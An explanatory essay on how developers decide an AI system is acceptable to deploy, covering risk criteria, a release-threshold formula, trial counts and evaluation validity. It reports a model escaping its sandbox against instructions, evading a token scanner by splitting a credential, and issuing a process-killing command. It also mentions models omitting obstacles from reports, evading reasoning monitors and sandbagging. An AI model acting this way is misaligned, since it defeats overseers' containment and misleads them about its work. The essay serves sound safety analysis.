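# Judging an AI system acceptable to deploy beyond passing its evaluations

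## What a decision to deploy involves besides test results

Before deploying an AI system, a developer normally runs evaluations, which are planned tests of the system's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. Deployment means putting the system to real use in a stated setting, inside or outside the developer's organisation. Before that happens, someone has to read the results and decide whether to rely on the system for a particular job, and they may be right to refuse even if all the results are good.

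### OpenAI's long-running model

Test results can miss behavior that matters. OpenAI, for example, allowed limited, monitored internal use of a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long stretches, the same model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that during this use the model behaved in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

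OpenAI describes two episodes in some detail. In one, the model found a real improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's rules call for a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read, on the public code site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules. Its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran, should have prevented this, but after an hour of looking, the model found a hole and posted the result to GitHub.

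In the other episode, the model noticed that other systems had already submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to fetch them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them only at run time, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It did not hide this from the user, and wrote in both its comments and its reasoning traces that it was trying to get around the scanner.

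OpenAI attributes the misses to the model's persistence. Earlier models stopped at a barrier and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. The sandbox's good record was therefore weaker evidence that it worked than it had seemed, since the record was partly due to earlier models giving up early. Many of the usual controls also check one action at a time, so they can miss a long run in which each step looks acceptable but the outcome is one nobody would have approved.

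OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen. It trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long runs, which its models had done badly. It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can halt the session and alert the user, and it gave users a better view of what the model had done. It then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the rating seems slightly too low. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

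This case seems to show that a serious developer's pre-deployment evaluations can miss behaviour that a period of limited use reveals, but it shows little more. All the facts come from OpenAI, which gives no rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model misbehaved in one session in ten or one in ten thousand, either before or after the changes. The replay used situations that the designers of the safeguards already knew about, and OpenAI notes that a rerun may not reproduce the original misconduct. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but this covers only what somebody noticed.

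The GitHub episode happened during an internal evaluation, which also complicates OpenAI's conclusion that deployment reveals what tests miss. The evaluation tested research skill but revealed a failure of obedience and containment. Limited access did not contain the consequences either. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it. The leak harmed nobody because it contained only a recipe for adjusting the learning rate during training, but pausing the model could not undo it.

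### A model and a model in a particular use

The safety of a deployment depends on the whole system, which includes the model, its harness (the software that feeds it tasks, gives it tools and carries out its actions), its system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs it), its permissions, any monitoring, and the people who use it. A change in any of these can change the system's behaviour, so it is not enough to ask whether the model is safe.

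*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise computer infrastructure, as measured by an evaluation OpenAI built, can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. A bad result for the bare model may therefore greatly overstate the product's risk. But a good result for the product applies only to that product. If a customer connects the same model to a different harness, with wider permissions and no monitor, nobody has tested that setup.

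A decision to deploy also involves considering use within the developer's own company. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the news site Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk. OpenAI's long-running model had no public users when it got out of its sandbox.

### Believing a system safe and accepting it

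Acceptance here means deciding to rely on a system for a stated use, which is different from believing that the system is safe. A manager may think there is a real chance that a drafting tool has a hidden fault and still accept it because a person reads every draft before it is sent out. She may also reject a system she thinks is very probably sound, because it can move money and a fault could cause a ruinous loss. Belief should follow the evidence, but acceptance also depends on the stakes, the alternatives and what anyone can do if the belief turns out to be wrong.

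In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen similarly distinguished accepting a scientific theory from believing that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, on his account, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it implies about observable things and events is correct. She may stay agnostic about the unobservable things behind them. She also commits to keep working within the theory and bets that it can account for whatever relevant phenomena turn up. Van Fraassen allows that she makes this commitment partly for practical reasons and that acceptance comes in degrees.

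An empirically adequate theory fits everything observable, including what nobody has observed or ever will. The philosopher Gideon Rosen compared the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable phenomena, past, present and future, with the hypothesis that it fits all the phenomena observed so far. The evidence in hand does not favour either over the other. Much the same holds of "this agent will behave acceptably in use" and "this agent has behaved acceptably in every test so far". The test results agree with both, but only the claim about use helps someone deciding about next week's users. The deployer therefore has to accept a claim that goes beyond her evidence, as van Fraassen's scientist does.

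Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, apply van Fraassen's account to AI models. They propose that whoever maintains an opaque model should also keep a simple, readable stand-in that reproduces every recorded output, and should commit to revising the stand-in whenever a new output disagrees with it. They ask for no guarantee about unrecorded behaviour, so their standard is much more modest than van Fraassen's. Their demonstration also shows how far accepting such a theory is from deciding to deploy the model. It uses a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes with 64% accuracy on its validation data. A good theory of that network has to reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes, so someone could fully accept the theory and still judge the network unfit for use.

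Accepting an AI system for deployment is similar in structure to accepting a theory in van Fraassen's sense. Both combine a belief that goes beyond the evidence with a commitment made for practical reasons, and both come in degrees (limited internal access is a weaker acceptance than general release). But the commitments differ. Van Fraassen's scientist bets that she will not have to give up her theory, whereas a deployer who has not decided in advance what would make her stop has made the wrong commitment. OpenAI could contain its long-running model because it was willing to give the model up, at least for a while. The two cases also differ in who bears the consequences of failure. A scientist whose theory fails has to revise her work, while a deployed agent's failures affect its users or strangers.

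Deploying a system also involves a different belief from accepting a theory. In van Fraassen's picture, accepting a theory involves believing it empirically adequate, and one observation that doesn't fit is enough to refute that belief. Almost everyone who deploys a system expects it to err sometimes, and their belief is about how often and how badly. The gap may be narrower than it looks, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relays Richard Healey's objection that scientists can accept theories without believing them empirically adequate. Van Fraassen's picture also has no counterpart to evaluation awareness, the usual name for the way some AI models behave differently when they are tested. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that more capable models notice the signs of an artificial test environment and adjust their behavior, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки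 ШІ* (2026).

Philosophers dispute whether anyone can accept a theory without believing it, a debate that *Reconstructed Empiricism* (Dellsén 2016) takes up. If believing something is just being ready to act on it, then anyone who releases a system believes it is safe, whatever she tells her colleagues. This objection is weaker for deployment than for physics, because in deployment the two attitudes lead to different conduct. Someone who merely accepts that a system is safe keeps the means of shutting it off and pays for a monitor on every run, which she would have no reason to pay for if she fully believed the system was safe.

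### What a pass mark leaves open

Many release processes include a pass mark, a score that the developer sets beforehand and the system must reach. Reaching it doesn't settle what the result shows about real use, how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, or which other considerations may count.

Evaluations can't cover all real use, partly because there are, as OpenAI put it in December, "far more situations than we can ever test". People can also interpret the same score differently. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to its system card (the safety document that goes with a release), the model scored about level with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. An optimist could find that reassuring. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, sees it as lost ground, because he expects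 evaluations to mislead more, and the challenge to grow, as models improve. The scores alone can't show which interpretation is right.

Deciding to deploy an AI system means choosing how much risk to tolerate, and test results alone can't settle that choice. If a test shows that a system fails at one task in five hundred, whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures are, who suffers from them and what those people were told. OpenAI's record suggests that the choice involves judgment. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, this model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and better in some tests at evading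 monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have weighed those regressions correctly, but someone had to weigh them, and a rule that no score may get worse would have blocked the release.

A decision to deploy can also involve considerations other than test results. Some are uncontroversial, such as whether the developer can withdraw the system quickly. Others concern the reasoning that connects the results to a verdict. A developer can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specified use in a specified setting. The most disputed considerations are theoretical virtues, such as simplicity or explanatory power, which scientists use to choose between theories that fit the same data. It is far from obvious that a simple explanation of an agent's good behaviour should make anyone more willing to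 release it.

### The worked case

The following sections use one invented example, with invented figures. A company has built an office agent that reads and answers email, keeps calendars, edits shared documents and files expense claims. It must decide whether to release the agent to the office staff of its client firms, most of whom have no technical training and will not check each step. Its reviewers suspect the agent may have a hidden tendency to act against its users. On some long tasks, when a user's instruction stands in the way of finishing, the agent would work around the instruction and leave that out of its report. This is a natural worry with agents because they act on their own and people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm, a point that NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Before looking at any test results,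 the reviewers put the probability that the agent has this fault at 5%. This prior probability measures their uncertainty about whether this one agent has the fault, not the share of its tasks that will go wrong.

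## Fixing the claim and the risk that may be accepted

Whether a 5% chance of a hidden fault is too high depends on what the company claims about its agent and how much risk it is willing to take. The company should settle both before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, a team that has worked on a product for a year and gets a slightly disappointing score will find it easy to decide that the original claim was a little narrower, or the risk limit a little higher, than it really was.

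### Writing the claim

"The office agent is safe" is not much use as a claim, because nobody could say what would show it to be false. One email to the wrong person probably wouldn't, and a leaked payroll file probably would, but there is a lot in between. A usable claim for the worked case (with invented details, like all its figures) might read:

> Version 1.0 of the office agent, in the company's own harness and with its standard permissions, is acceptable for handling email, calendars, shared documents and expense claims for office staff who do not check each step. This holds for six months, as long as a monitor compares every run with the user's instructions and the company can switch the agent off everywhere within an hour. The suspected fault is that, in more than one in fifty long tasks where an instruction stands in the way of finishing, the agent works around the instruction and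 leaves that out of its report. The agent is unlikely enough to have this fault that releasing it is better than leaving staff to do the work themselves.

Defining "unlikely enough" requires a risk acceptance criterion, a rule about how much risk of which harm the company may take. The claim specifies the other details because changing any of them could make it false. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most dangerous capabilities, treats a significant change in how people can use an existing model as a possible reason to assess it again. One of its examples is letting customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data.

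The claim also has to describe the users as they are. A claim that covered only staff who read every step would be easier to defend, but it would leave out almost everyone at the client firms. The claim must also cover more than the uses the company has in mind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that decision-makers must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. An employee who asks the office agent to word a doubtful expense claim so that it gets through is a foreseeable misuse, and a manager who uses it to draft dismissal letters may be an unintended use.

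The time limit exists because the reasons for accepting a system can stop applying. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. For the office agent, one such condition might be a new feature that lets it pay invoices.

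The one-in-fifty figure is somewhat arbitrary, but some figure is necessary. Without one, people can call a bad run a one-off mistake or a tendency depending on whether they want to release the agent.

Developers do write claims at roughly this level of detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) into numbered claims, including that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Separating known from unknown misalignment is useful because the two need different evidence. But readers can check "low" and "very unlikely" only against a stated scale, and they must still decide whether the risk is low enough to accept.

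### Four kinds of criterion

The simplest criterion is a fixed numerical limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as about the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. To apply such a limit, a company names the harm, sets the highest probability it will tolerate, estimates the actual probability and compares the two. The rule permits any risk below the limit, even one that would cost almost nothing to remove.

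A company can also easily meet a fixed limit by choosing a convenient unit. Suppose it allows one unauthorised email per 100,000 tasks. If 10,000 people each give the agent 20 tasks a day, the agent can send two unauthorised emails every day and stay within the limit. The company can also split one risk into several and test each part against the full allowance.

Some numbers in developers' policies determine which harms count but don't limit how probable those harms may be. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold and includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property losses in a single incident.

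Another criterion, from British safety law, requires a developer to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer lists the measures that could reduce the risk, estimates what each would cost and how much risk it would remove, and adopts every measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The remaining risk is then acceptable. An English court used the idea of gross disproportion in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). It favours safety, because a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory.

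ALARP requires cheap safety improvements even when a system already meets a fixed limit. But the developer usually supplies the cost estimates and may not look hard for further measures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company with thin margins could call that grossly disproportionate for an office agent, and an outsider would struggle to contradict it. ALARP on its own would also allow a very dangerous system if no practicable measure made it safer. British regulators avoid this by combining ALARP with an upper limit on risk that no activity may normally exceed.

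A third approach requires only that the new system be no worse than the present alternative. French railway engineers have long used a version of this rule for new equipment. Its advantage is that it does not hold a machine to a standard that people fail every day, since office staff also ignore instructions and leave things out of reports. But if the present alternative is bad, the rule permits something equally bad, and a developer who chooses the comparison can choose a poor one. The office agent might look excellent compared with an overworked temp but mediocre compared with the careful assistant it would actually replace.

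Average harm also doesn't show when the harm occurs or who suffers it. Human assistants make different mistakes on different days, whereas all copies of the agent share the same faults. An agent that does no more harm in a year than people do could still do most of that harm in one week, at every client at once. It may also shift harm from one group to another, for instance from the staff who used to do the filing to the customers whose records they kept.

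The last criterion is marginal risk, which counts only what a release adds to risks that already exist. The company would ask how much worse off the world is with the agent in it, given what other developers have already released, instead of whether the agent is worse than the clerk it replaces. This makes good sense for some kinds of misuse, because refusing to release a model protects nobody if a criminal can already get the same help from a freely available one.

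An argument from marginal risk is much less convincing when the danger comes from the system's own behaviour. The office company could argue that rival agents also work around instructions, so its own faulty agent adds little risk. That would be relevant only if its clients would otherwise have bought a rival agent, and many might have carried on without one. The baseline also rises with each release. If five developers in turn each release a system that adds 10% to the existing risk, each can call its own contribution small, but the total rises by 61%.

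### The criteria in developers' policies

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model whose capabilities reach the level it calls High. At the next level up, Critical, it also requires them during development. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause severe harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

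The standard resembles ALARP in aiming to reduce risk, but it has neither a cost test nor a numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This seems right, since two honest members of the advisory group could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its risk was sufficiently small, with nothing in the text to settle the disagreement.

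OpenAI also allows itself to argue from marginal risk. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition stops two companies from each justifying weaker safeguards by pointing to the other, because they can't both be the more protective one. It doesn't stop a company from keeping its safeguards only slightly more protective than those of the least careful developer in the industry.

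That text dates from April 2025. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after its model Astra came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a new part of the process and said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. These changes require someone to judge the risk at more points, but the post gives no figure for how much is acceptable.

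The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define and justify criteria for accepting systemic risks, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Systemic risks are roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Developers write the criteria themselves, so they are agreeing to follow a standard of their own.

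OpenAI's published Frontier Governance Framework summarizes how it does this. Under the framework, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers and won't deploy a model whose residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". So OpenAI's acceptable level of risk under the Code depends on the phrase in the Preparedness Framework. That may be deliberate, since OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published the new framework in May.

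Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed standard. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and version 3.4 (July 2026) keeps the change. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

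Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision. If marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's models add to that from everyone else's, plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small.

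Anthropic still has a duty to delay in one situation. If it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to pause.

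Critics disagree about how much was lost. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that version 3.0 requires nothing before a release and that Anthropic both makes the argument for safety and judges whether it is good enough. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, is more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, though it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

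Later versions of the policy partly answer thezvi's objection. Anthropic (2026) records that version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and under version 3.4 the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions. But the policy sets no level of risk at which the officer must refuse approval.

None of these policies would help the office company much, because they concern catastrophes. An agent that quietly ignores a secretary's instructions is far below all their thresholds. The company has to set its own limit, and it needs a reason for the number it chooses.

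### Why the cost of a mistake matters

Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis about the world, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. In the best-known account of this decision, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that it depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. How serious a mistake would be is partly an ethical question, so accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

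OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This makes sense if wrongly treating a model as harmless is much worse than wrongly treating it as dangerous, though it would be odd as a plain reading of the evidence.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought scientists should state how probable each hypothesis is and let other people act on that, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Part of his reason was that how serious an error is depends on what the hypothesis is used for. A physician and a veterinarian may both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, and they can reasonably demand different levels of certainty. A scientist who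 accepts the hypothesis decides for both of them how much certainty is enough.

This is good advice for the people who evaluate AI systems. A law firm has far more to lose than a flower shop, but both get the same verdict if the testers of the office agent report only "pass". A probability would let each apply its own limit.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who states a probability has still accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is, so the problem comes back. Jeffrey could fairly answer that being 5% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a claim about one's own confidence. Heather Douglas's objection is more troublesome. She argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, from research on a family of toxic chemicals called dioxins, different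 pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it, and wrongly calling it harmless is a different kind of mistake from wrongly calling it cancerous.

The testers of the office agent will face the same problem. Suppose a user tells the agent not to contact a supplier, and it asks a colleague to contact them instead and mentions this only vaguely in its report. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as working around the instruction, and a few dozen such decisions could change the final probability substantially. Gregor Betz, defending the older ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), answers that scientists can hedge. The testers could grade every doubtful run strictly, then leniently, and report both results. That works when the results are close. But if strict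 grading gives 4% and lenient grading gives 0.3%, the decision may depend on which result is used, and reporting both leaves that choice to someone else.

Someone still has to decide whether to release the agent. Jeffrey's scientist can stop after stating a probability, but a manager who stops there has left the agent unreleased, with all the drawbacks of withholding it. She needs a rule for turning a probability into a yes or a no. Jeffrey would probably not have objected, since he thought that people should act on their probabilities together with what they value. His reply moves the value judgement from the tester to the manager, and for deployment most of it probably belongs with her, because she is the one who can be held accountable for it.

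### Deriving the 1% threshold

The manager can work out such a rule from the losses that the two possible mistakes would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has the fault, *W* the loss from withholding a sound agent, and *D* the loss from releasing a faulty one. In the simplest version, the right decision causes no loss.

| | The agent has the fault | The agent does not have the fault |
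|---|---|---|
| Release | *D* | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | *W* |

If she releases the agent, the expected cost is *p* × *D*, because the mistake costs *D* and happens with probability *p*. If she withholds it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Releasing is the better choice when

*pD* < (1 − *p*)*W*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*W* + *D*) < *W*, and dividing by *W* + *D* gives the threshold:

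*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Suppose the company judges that releasing a faulty agent would be 99 times as bad as withholding a sound one. The threshold is then *W* / 100*W*, or 1%, so "unlikely enough" in the claim means a probability below 1%. At the reviewers' starting figure of 5%, the expected loss is 4.95*W* from releasing the agent and 0.95*W* from withholding it, so the company should not release it on what it knows before testing. At 0.5%, the expected losses would be about 0.5*W* and 1*W*, so the company should release it.

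The threshold still depends on a value judgement, which is the choice of 99 as the ratio of *D* to *W*. If *D* were only 19 times *W*, the threshold would be 5%, and anyone who could argue the ratio down slightly further could release the agent without running any tests. The company should therefore fix the ratio before it has results to defend. It should also avoid counting the monitor twice. If the monitor would prevent half the harm from a faulty agent, *D* falls to 49.5 times *W* and the threshold rises to about 2%, but this adjustment is legitimate only if the 99 did not already allow for the monitor. In the worked case it did, since the claim assumes that the monitor is running, so the threshold stays at 1%.

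### What the formula leaves out

*W* and *D* are totals, so the formula doesn't account for who bears them. Here the company would bear much of the cost of withholding the agent, through lost sales, while the client firms' staff and the people they write to would bear most of the harm if it were faulty. If the company counted only the tenth of *D* that fell on itself, its threshold would be about 9% and it would release the agent untested. Even with the full *D*, the formula allows enough benefit to others to outweigh harm to people who never agreed to use the agent. Many people would reject that on moral grounds when the harm is serious.

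The formula also treats the two mistakes as equally final. A company that wrongly withholds an agent in March can release it in April, but nobody can recall a confidential email once a stranger has read it. One could account for this by increasing *D*, but it is hard to say by how much, and a single total would no longer show which part of the harm money could repair.

The threshold for release also depends on the option of waiting, because the choice is seldom between releasing now and never releasing. Suppose that another month of testing would almost certainly reveal the fault if it is there, and that the loss from holding back a sound agent for that month would be only 0.1*W*. The threshold for releasing it immediately then falls from 1% to about 0.1%. For an agent with a 0.5% chance of the fault, another month of testing would be better than immediate release, although immediate release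 would be better than abandoning the agent. A small trial with a few clients would change the losses again.

Finally, the 1% applies to only one suspected fault. An agent could pass the test for that fault and still leak documents or invent expenses, and several small probabilities can add up to a large one. Passing also doesn't excuse the company from making easy improvements. If asking the user to confirm each outgoing email would remove most of the remaining harm with little effort, ALARP would require it even at 0.5%, and the formula gives no reason to leave it out.

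## Working out what the evaluation results show

Once the company has fixed its claim and its 1% threshold, it can test the office agent. If the agent behaves well in every trial, the reviewers have to decide how far to lower their starting figure of 5%. That depends partly on the number of trials, which is easy to work out, and partly on whether the trials would have exposed the fault if the agent had it, which is much harder to establish.

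### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails each task with the same probability *p* (a failure rate here, where the previous section used *p* for the probability that the agent has the fault). The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean record would be surprising for a system this bad, and the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. The number of trials has to satisfy

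(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*, so the number of trials needed is about 3/*p*. To claim a failure rate below one in ten thousand, the company needs 29,956 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 47,400 trials in total.

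The suspected fault in the worked case would appear far more often, in more than one in fifty of the relevant long tasks. For a rate of one in fifty, the formula requires only 149 clean trials, which the company could probably run in a day.

Rare failures still matter when thousands of people use an agent every day. A talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes one way to account for them. The speaker's team gathers statistics from single interactions, simulates a year-long deployment with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and works backwards to the threshold the small tests should use.

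The formula holds only if the trials are independent, they come from real use, and somebody notices every failure. Testers seldom meet all three conditions. If they write thirty scenarios and make a thousand versions of each by changing names and dates, an agent that handles one version well will probably handle the others, so they may learn little more from 30,000 trials than from thirty. If the graders miss half of all failures, the company needs about twice as many clean trials. Checking 30,000 runs by hand at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, which is one reason companies often leave the grading to other AI models.

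Safety engineers faced a harder version of this problem in the 1990s, with software for aircraft and other life-critical systems. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that someone who watches a program run for some period without failing, and has no other information, should put its chance of surviving the same period again at only about one half. Evidence about the program's design and its developers' past work helps a little, but they concluded that even all the evidence together can't support a claim that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours.

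Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid such long testing by running several separately written versions of a program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli argued that the versions may fail on the same inputs, and that ruling this out would take as much testing as the original problem.

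An office agent can fail far more often than once in a billion hours and still be acceptable, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, so the number of trials isn't the main obstacle for most AI products. But the point about shared failures applies directly to a company that uses one language model to check another.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can have plenty of trials and still measure something other than the risk. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments and recommends asking what the researchers actually measured and which claims that supports. Many tests provide poor support for the claims based on them. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 79% of benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or a fail and ignore how severe each failure is. On such a benchmark, an office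 agent that hides a skipped reminder gets the same score as one that hides a leaked payroll file. The paper also points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, distinguishes a model's tendency to cause harm, which a safety evaluation should measure, from its specific capabilities. Anthropic also concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

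Its main example of a bad measure is the refusal rate. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would give no help to a user in crisis. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The office agent needs a similar pair of measures, because an agent that stopped to ask the user at every obstacle would never work around an instruction, but nobody would want to use it.

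Anthropic also objects to single-question tests. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who disguises a romance scam as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, where each question may look harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, so the conversation can develop differently each time, and failing the tested model if it responds badly at any point. For the office agent, the simulated user could add an awkward instruction halfway through a long task, when the agent would be most likely to work around it.

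Anthropic also recommends that developers check AI graders against human experts, because the graders may overlook harmful content, favour long answers or prefer models from their own developer. It wants developers to report statistical uncertainty and describe the test setup well enough for others to repeat it. A grader who saw only the office agent's final report could not detect the suspected fault, because the fault consists partly of what the report leaves out. The grader has to compare the report with a full log of the agent's actions.

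A good measure can also become unreliable if developers train on it. Anthropic warns that a model may recognise test questions from its training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected customers, describes a defence against this. When an audit or a monitor reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a separate small test that recreates it and tries out fixes on that test. It then uses training data that differs from the small test too, and never trains directly on the audit or the monitor. The office company needs a similar rule. If its agent fails and engineers adjust it until it passes the same 149 tasks, the pass is very little evidence of how the agent will do on the next 149.

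The rule is hard to keep. Anthropic found that a technical error had given the software that rewards the model access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, including office tasks. Such training could teach a model to write more innocent-looking reasoning, and Anthropic does not know how much effect it had.

### Abilities and situations the tests miss

A poor score on a test of ability may mean only that the testers did not bring out all the model can do. Testers can raise the score with better instructions, more attempts, more tools or further training, work that researchers call elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Seeing the agent hide a workaround once shows that it can, but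 an agent that never does so may lack the ability or may not have had a good enough opportunity in the tests.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of doing too little to elicit their models' capabilities, and of rarely explaining why results that often look strong should count as evidence of safety. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic admitted that it had less confidence in the result of its test of whether that model could time rare harmful actions well, because it had under-elicited the model. He would treat future models as having this ability, since a model that had it would have an incentive to fail the test.

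Sandbagging is failing a test on purpose. Anthropic saw something like it once with Mythos Preview, when the model had several solutions to a research task that scored better than it could have achieved fairly and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. The model also scored low on a separate test of hiding a secret task. To check whether it was sandbagging there, Anthropic trained a variant to refuse less, and the variant did no better. Refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, though the variant might still have done badly on purpose for some other reason.

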